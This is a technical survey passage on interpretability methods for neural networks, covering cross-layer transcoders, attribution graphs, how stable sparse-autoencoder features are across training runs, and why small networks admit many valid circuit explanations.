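A standard crosscoder cannot show the order in which a network computes things, because a latent that helps to rebuild layer 2 may depend on activations from layer 9. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this problem because each latent reads from one layer and contributes only to that layer and later ones. It also predicts the outputs of the feed-forward steps from their inputs, rather than rebuilding the activations it reads. An ordinary transcoder does this for a single step, and a cross-layer transcoder does it for all of them together.

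In the version from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the latents at layer $l$ read the residual stream $x^l$, and the output of that layer's feed-forward step is approximately a sum over latents from the same layer and all earlier ones:

$$z^l = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{k\le l} W_{\text{out}}^{k\to l}z^k.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Replacing the real feed-forward outputs with the predictions $\hat y^l$ gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

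To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact replacement for that prompt alone and draw it as a graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt, then fix its attention patterns and the factors that rescale its activations.
2. They replace the feed-forward outputs with the transcoder's predictions and add back the error at every layer and token. The result matches the original model's output exactly.
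3. They draw a node for each active latent, input token, error term and likely output token.
4. They link the nodes by how much one directly contributes to another.
5. They remove nodes and links that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Fixing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes the direct links between latents linear. Suppose a latent at layer 3 has an activation of 2 and, per unit of activation, adds 0.5 at layer 3 and 0.3 at layer 4 along the direction that a latent at layer 5 reads. Ignoring routes through attention, the link between them has a weight of 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. The sum of all the links into the layer 5 latent is the value compared with its threshold.

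Sharing latents across layers shortens the paths through these graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents at layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The graphs can also be used to predict the effects of interventions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, the graph has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. More broadly, the influence of one latent on another in the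 graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent in the real model. This is good evidence that the graphs often identify latents that matter.

### What the replacement may get wrong

Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, it cannot explain them. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". The graph shows that information about "Sally" reached the output, but not why the model attended to that word, which is most of what we would want to know.

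More generally, a replacement can produce the right activations by a different method from the original's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same list in different ways. The exact match on a single prompt doesn't show that the methods are the same, because the added error terms guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same changes to the replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

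In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network whose computation is known. It takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ *and* $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer detects the differences and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Removing the real second-layer neuron breaks the network, so the transcoder had left out a necessary step.

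The sparsity penalty encourages this. The usual cross-layer transcoder joins a latent's directions at different layers into one long vector and penalises its length, like the smaller version of the crosscoder penalty above. Writing to four layers with directions of length 1 then counts as length 2, not 4. Once an early latent is active, having it write the result of a later computation often adds less to the penalty than activating another latent for that computation.

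In language models, the evidence is less direct. Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while separate transcoders trained under matched conditions had similar numbers at every layer. They also examined how Gemma-2-2B continues the text of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The separate transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the prediction to "selling". The same intervention worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these latents, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text.

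Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the memorisation account could be correct, because nobody knows the true computation. But the effect on the invented licence is hard to explain by memorisation alone, so the missing latents are a real gap.

### Where the methods stand

Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute because each layer needs a separate set of output directions for every later layer. For our 12-layer transformer with 768-number activations and eight latents per dimension, the 12 encoders and 78 decoders would contain about 425 million weights, compared with 124 million parameters in GPT-2 Small itself. Barez and colleagues cite about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors for Gemma-2-9B, and found few studies that had used the method. More researchers can now train these transcoders for smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a public software library, trained one for Llama-3.2-1B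 in 17 hours on eight H100s. Its transcoders reach an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8.

Coverage is also uneven. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. With exactly 10 active latents per layer, the transcoders left an average of 27.6% of the variation in the feed-forward outputs unexplained, and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Allocating the same total of 360 active latents freely among the layers reduced the average only to 27.1%, so the middle of the network remains hard to describe. Layer 3 then used nearly as many latents as the hardest layers, although its output was easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues link this to the small penalty for letting early latents write to later layers, which Lange and colleagues had described.

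Errors accumulate across layers, so a replacement that reconstructs each layer fairly well may not work as a whole. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes the accuracy of individual reconstructions from how closely the full replacement matches the original's behaviour. In image classification, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing late layers barely affected performance, but replacing all layers for all parts of the image reduced it. Cross-layer transcoders did about as well as separate transcoders for each layer.

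The broadest recent comparison comes from Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. Their own method keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but trains the latents at one layer to predict those at the next, working backwards from the output. They compared it with seven other methods on eight language models. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Large, averaged over five seeds:

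| Method | Link concentration | Output change | Effect of removal | Sentiment shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.095 | 0.079 | 0.133 |
| Separate SAEs | 0.231 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.146 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.067 | 0.161 | 0.170 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.178 |
| SAEs trained to preserve the output | 0.327 | 0.049 | 0.191 | 0.174 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.197 |

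Link concentration is the share of a latent's links to the next layer that goes to its five strongest partners, so a latent with a high value is easier to follow. Output change measures how far the model's predictions move when a reconstruction replaces one layer's activation, and lower is better. The effect of removal is the further change after deleting the most active latents. Sentiment shift measures how much more positive or negative generated text becomes when the latents are steered, for a fixed amount of overall change in the output.

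Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders beat ordinary separate SAEs on every measure here, but the best results come from a different method that also uses separate dictionaries. Link concentration is weak evidence for the sparse-to-sparse method because the method's training directly encourages concentrated links, much as the global concept vector's training rewarded agreement between layers. The interventions are more convincing evidence. The comparison did not include Demou and colleagues' fmxcoder or the transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

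The shared encoder, which has to detect each latent with the same direction at every layer, did worst throughout, which fits the earlier evidence of drift. The sparse-to-sparse method allows features to change direction and to split. In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues followed a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17 and found a clear successor at each step. But a latent for speech split into one for what someone said and another for who said it. A crosscoder could list all three speech latents, but its dictionary would not show that one had split into the other two.

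## Whether repeated training finds the same features

Most of the dictionaries described so far came from a single training run. If a second run on the same activations produced different latents, the dictionary would partly reflect the run rather than the network. Researchers check this with the stability test mentioned earlier, comparing SAEs that differ only in their seed. (Comparing dictionaries from different networks is a separate problem.)

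### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 3,012 in another. A comparison therefore starts by pairing latents whose directions are similar. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Many studies count two latents as the same feature if the cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is well above what chance would produce. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 other random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

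Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching allows each partner only once and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity.

Suppose the first dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the second contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both of the first dictionary's latents with (1, 0) in the second, and their cosines of 1 and 0.8 pass the threshold. One-to-one matching can use (1, 0) only once, so it pairs (0.8, 0.6) with (0, 1), and their cosine of 0.6 fails. All or half of the first dictionary's latents therefore have a match, depending on the rule.

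### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of one-to-one matching. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

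The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were compared. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these latents had good labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active, but its cosine similarity to the latent it was paired with in another run was only 0.10.

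In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the latents, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

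The average reappearance rate is also the average share of latents that one SAE has in common with another, so the 75% and 30% figures measure the same quantity. The gap between them doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because Llama 3 8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2, its dictionary was eight times larger, and its SAEs were trained on a feed-forward layer instead of the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no such effect at layer 7 of GPT-2, but at layer 7 of Pythia-160M the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents.

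The studies also used different matching rules. Switching between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching made little difference in either study, but requiring the encoder directions to match as well can make a large difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that, in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, about 48% of latents had a close neighbour by decoder direction alone, but under 2% met Paulo and Belrose's criterion, which also requires the encoder directions to match. The 75% for GPT-2 would probably be lower under that criterion too.

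### What the stable latents contribute

To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Even so, removing unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions. Removing stable latents worsened both much more.

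This is good evidence that most of the useful signal is in the stable latents. However, both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters only in rare situations would barely affect them. An auditor looking for a dangerous capability may care about such latents.

The two groups' labels also differed. Unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 predicted a latent's group from its label alone with 88% accuracy on 100 labels.

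The type of SAE made a considerable difference. These are some of the results for layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of coefficients | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK (keeps the $k$ largest) | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
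| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The basic design with a sparsity penalty was by far the most stable, but it reconstructed the activations least accurately. Stability and accuracy seem to trade off, though not strictly. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, but it used more active latents per token. The ranking may not hold everywhere, since Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that another group found TopK SAEs more consistent than the basic design. Longer training helped at first, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

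### Different directions, same space

When a latent fails to reappear, the second run may have missed something, or it may have described the same thing with different directions. Suppose that one dictionary contains the four axis directions

$$(1,0,0,0),\quad (0,1,0,0),\quad (0,0,1,0),\quad (0,0,0,1),$$

and another contains the rows of a 4 by 4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

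The four axis directions and the four Hadamard directions all have length 1, and the cosine between any axis direction and any Hadamard direction is 0.5 or −0.5. No pair reaches the 0.7 needed for a match, so the reappearance rate is zero. But each set can rebuild any list of four numbers exactly. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) is twice the first axis direction and also the sum of all four Hadamard directions.

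For the activation (2, 0, 0, 0), the sparsity penalty is 2 with a dictionary of axis directions and 4 with a dictionary of Hadamard directions. These values are swapped for (1, 1, 1, 1). If activations are spread evenly in all directions and coefficients can be negative, the average penalty is the same for both dictionaries. Which one a training run finds may then depend only on its starting weights.

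Both sets trivially span the same space, because the space has only four dimensions. It would be more impressive if the four numbers were part of a 768-number activation and two runs kept finding the same four-dimensional slice. Gerasimov and colleagues report something similar in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for other runs' unstable latents almost as well as for its own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run worked about equally well on another.

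However, by a measure called effective rank, the unstable directions occupied about 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. Two random subspaces that large would overlap a lot by chance, so the transfer of the classifier is more convincing than the overlap.

A synthetic test shows that this mechanism can produce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane much better than chance. The test doesn't prove that all unstable latents in GPT-2 arise this way, but for those that do, a label on one direction is less reliable than a description of the whole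 subspace.

### Plausible labels for random networks

If a latent does not reappear when training is repeated, a good label may not be enough to show that it represents something real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the same idea as the randomisation test for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent.

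For the larger models, labels from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where a trained network received fresh random noise instead of each token's starting vector.

The labels for random networks were correct. A random network usually gives "dog" the same starting vector every time, and traces of this vector remain in later layers. A latent can therefore respond to "dog" and get an accurate label, although the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. They leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained networks, and claim only that average label scores fail to show it.

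When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many labels still scored well. This is a strong reason to measure stability as well as label quality.

### Larger dictionaries, different latents

Even if every seed gave the same dictionary, changing the dictionary's size might give a different one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones). They compared eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

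To test for completeness, researchers "stitched" latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. If a latent's cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, adding it usually reduced the reconstruction error, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest latent in the smallest SAE was only about 0.3. Adding latents that did have a close match usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

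Larger dictionaries are more complete but tend to be less atomic. As in the "cat plus car" example, the sparsity penalty favours separate latents for combinations, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two to describe a blue square, while one with nine can have a latent for every combination and so needs only one.

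Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, which takes the directions of another SAE's latents as input and rewrites each as a sum of "meta-latents". It described 49,152 latents using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein was a sum of meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

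The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. It also has its own sparsity constraint, so there is no more reason to think its parts are the true units, and the network may well use "Einstein" as a single unit. More importantly, the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. A single latent in one dictionary can correspond to a combination of several in another, and nothing in the activations shows which dictionary size is right. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that works best for the task.

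### Archetypal SAEs and their starting point

Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more stable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, did so by keeping every direction close to the data. They first grouped the activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm and took the centre $c_j$ of each. The direction of latent $i$ is then a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction:

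$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}c_j + r_i, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,\quad \lVert r_i\rVert\le\delta.$$

For the vision model DINOv2, matched latents from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs. The explained variance was almost the same.

But in the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, with no correction. If the runs use the same centres, they begin with *identical* dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung therefore tested whether the stability came from the constraint or from the shared start. They measured the distance between two trained dictionaries as 1 minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching:

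| Training | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed activations better. In a longer experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. The distance between them fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

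Two runs can be made to agree by starting them from the same point and training them in the same way. Their agreement is evidence about the network only if they start from different points and become more alike during training, a process Brzozowski and Chung call stabilisation. Reusing a starting point may still be convenient, since it gives colleagues the same dictionary to work with, but it doesn't make that dictionary more likely to be correct.

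They also found that cosines can exaggerate agreement. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. This kind of correction reduced the average cosine between the cluster centres for Pythia-160M from 0.36 to about 0.

The critique covers one class of images and one layer of one language model, and didn't include a search for better settings, so the constraint may help elsewhere. It also doesn't address Fel and colleagues' other results, such as better recovery of known objects from synthetic collages. But it removes the main evidence that the constraint itself makes dictionaries stable.

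### Aligned training, weight penalties and pooling

Another approach restricts how each latent's encoder direction $e$ relates to its decoder direction $d$. Suppose that an activation is exactly $\alpha d$. Ignoring biases, the latent's activation is $\alpha(e\cdot d)$ and its reconstruction is $\alpha(e\cdot d)d$, which is correct only if $e\cdot d=1$. Ordinary training often leaves this product near zero. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, fix it at 1 by computing the encoder direction from a freely trainable vector $a$:

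$$e = a + \frac{1-a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d.$$

With $d=(0.6,0.8)$ and $a=(1,0)$, for example, $e=(1.24,0.32)$ and the product is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1.

On a layer of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained this way with different seeds were more alike than standard ones throughout training, which is better evidence than agreement only at the end. Nearly all their latents were in use, whereas about a fifth of the latents in standard SAEs of the basic design never activated. The constraint still leaves some ambiguity, because the axis directions and the Hadamard directions both satisfy it if each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding.

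Jedryszek and Crook instead added a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met the strict matching criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%, but around 90% of the latents collapsed. At the sparsity level they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare it with an SAE that had about 1,700 latents from the start.

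They also report that steering text with a latent succeeded about twice as often, in 13.0% of attempts instead of 6.3%. However, the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents, for which they could not get a valid label. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 8.0%, which removes most of the improvement.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined the results of several training runs without changing the training method. They pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. Few of its latents were unstable, as expected, since they had been selected for reappearing. The new SAE also explained about as much variance as a standard one, so the method improved stability without reducing accuracy. However, it requires training several SAEs to produce one.

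### When is an SAE identifiable?

None of these remedies guarantees that only one dictionary is possible. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set out conditions under which independent runs must nearly agree. Let $D$ and $D'$ be the dictionaries from two runs, with one direction per column, and let $z$ and $z'$ be their codes, the lists of coefficients for the same activation. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, there are small numbers $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_z$ such that

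$$\lVert D-D'\Pi^{\mathsf T}\rVert\le\epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert z-\Pi z'\rVert\le\epsilon_z,$$

where $\Pi$ only reorders latents and flips their signs.

The definition includes the codes because two runs could learn the same dictionary but activate different latents for the same representation. For example, the earlier dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild (3, 4) from either the code (3, 4, 0) or the code (0, 0, 5). This would affect anyone who traces circuits through the active latents, and circuits can also fail to be unique for other reasons.

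The main condition rules out such cases by requiring that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every $z$ that uses only latents active in some pair of observed inputs. In the example, the difference between the two codes is (3, 4, −5). Its squared length is 50, but its reconstruction is (0, 0), so the condition fails for any $\delta$ below 1. If the condition holds, two different codes cannot produce the same activation. Latents must also occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, and the reconstruction error has to be small.

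Nelson and colleagues tried to meet these conditions by changing a TopK SAE in steps. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty for violating the inequality, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines its code over five rounds. The table gives the average cosine between matched latents and the overlap in active latents, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

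| SAE | Synthetic data: cosine | Synthetic data: overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| And the penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| And the new encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data with independent random features, the full method recovered almost the same dictionary and codes every time. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four methods but was slightly less stable than the ordinary TopK SAE. Just allowing negative coefficients gave the most stable results. Two runs then shared about 31 of the 40 active latents per token (an overlap of 0.631), compared with 23 for TopK.

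Nelson and colleagues blame the training process, which may fail to reach the solutions the theory describes. Reconstruction error is probably also part of the problem, because their guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero. The full method's error was 0.001 on the synthetic data but 0.148 on Pythia's activations, which were scaled to length 1.

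## Small networks with many valid explanations

When two SAEs disagree, there might still be one best explanation, but no one can check every dictionary that might fit a language model to find it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, made a complete search possible by training networks of about ten neurons on simple logic tasks. They searched for algorithms rather than dictionaries, looking for the logical steps each network carries out and the neurons that carry them out. Even in these tiny networks, they usually found many incompatible explanations that passed the standard tests perfectly.

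### Two ways to search

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit is a part of the network that contains at least one path from inputs to outputs. To test a circuit, Méloux and colleagues deleted all the other neurons and connections and ran what was left. The circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit's output differs from the full network's, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero.

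In these experiments, an interpretation sets a threshold for each neuron in the circuit, treats activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and names the logic gate that would produce those values. It must also be consistent, which means that applying it before or after the network's next step gives the same result. If $h$ contains the activations that feed into neuron $j$, and $\tau$ turns activations into 0s and 1s, then

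$$\tau_j\bigl(\mathrm{net}_j(h)\bigr) = \mathrm{gate}_j\bigl(\tau(h)\bigr).$$

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that hold its variables. The test here is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation of the chosen neurons. They then run it on another input, the base, with the recorded activation pasted in. The network's answer should match the algorithm's answer when the corresponding variable is swapped in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of inputs for which it does:

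$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b\in X}\sum_{s\in X}\mathbf{1}\bigl[N_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=A_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $V$ the chosen neurons, $v$ the variable they are supposed to hold, and $b$ and $s$ the base and source. If every variable scores 1, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network for these interventions. The strictest versions also require each variable to have its own group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a variable is represented.

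### One network that computes XOR

The function XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute it, and found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 consistent interpretations. One of these circuits uses two neurons in the first hidden layer, which we can call P and Q. The thresholds that separate their activations are:

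| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| one 0 and one 1 | between −0.003 and 0.321 | between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| 1 and 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

With P's threshold at −0.003 and Q's at 0.693, P stands for "not both" and Q for "neither". With P's threshold at 0.321 and Q's at 0.230, these meanings are swapped. Either way, a neuron in the next layer computes "if not both, then neither", which is true when the inputs are equal, and the output neuron reverses this to give XOR. Both interpretations are consistent and give the right answer for all four inputs. Other interpretations of the same circuit change the algorithm. In one, a different neuron in the second layer has already computed XOR, and the output neuron copies it.

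Some of this conflict arises because the search allowed only two values per neuron. P and Q each have three levels, so if the search allowed three values, we could describe both neurons as recording how many inputs are 1.

The interchange test is harder to pass. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them passed on this network, in a total of 12 placements. One formula is "at least one, and not both". Neuron Q has to hold "not both", but either P or a third neuron, R, can hold "at least one". Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0). Swapping in the source's value for "at least one" changes the algorithm's answer from 1 to 0. Pasting in the source activation of either P or R changes the network's answer in the same way. Both placements of the formula get perfect scores on the test.

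The 12 placements overstate the problem, because the four formulas form two pairs that differ only in which value counts as 1. For example, "at least one, and not both" is the same as "not (both or neither)" with the labels reversed. If we ignore such relabelling, six placements remain. None of them has P as "not both" and Q as "neither", so the interchange test would apparently reject the first of the two interpretations above. Interventions therefore narrow the choice, but not to one explanation. (They don't account for the whole drop from 114,230, since the two searches considered different candidates.)

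### How the counts changed

Another XOR network of the same size had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers of circuits are higher, because this search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

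Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The counts fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A likely reason is that a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

Stricter training helped less. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but not the number of places in the network where each one fit. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Random networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so training cannot be the only reason a network has more than one.

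### Adding criteria

Méloux and colleagues doubt that we can settle on a single explanation just by preferring the simplest. Simplicity did not single one out in their experiments, and they question whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Ann". They found a subnetwork for this with only three connections, few enough that it might seem to be the single simplest mechanism. However, they could exclude any one of those connections and still find another subnetwork that did the task well.

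Another response is to require an explanation to match the network under more interventions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. How much this helps depends on how freely researchers may match the network's states to the explanation's variables. Most researchers don't require a variable to occupy particular neurons. They transform the activations with an alignment map, usually a rotation, then swap part of the result and transform it back.

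Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, *every* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *every* network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
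- the steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can recover the input from the activation, and so compute the value of any proposed variable. The third means it can output an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. Together, they allow the map itself to carry out the algorithm's computation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned. On a version of the name task, nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps approached a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance during training. This is a reason to prefer linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify the preference formally. A more direct check is to test a map on sentences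 with names that were absent from its training data, and the nonlinear map scored poorly on these.

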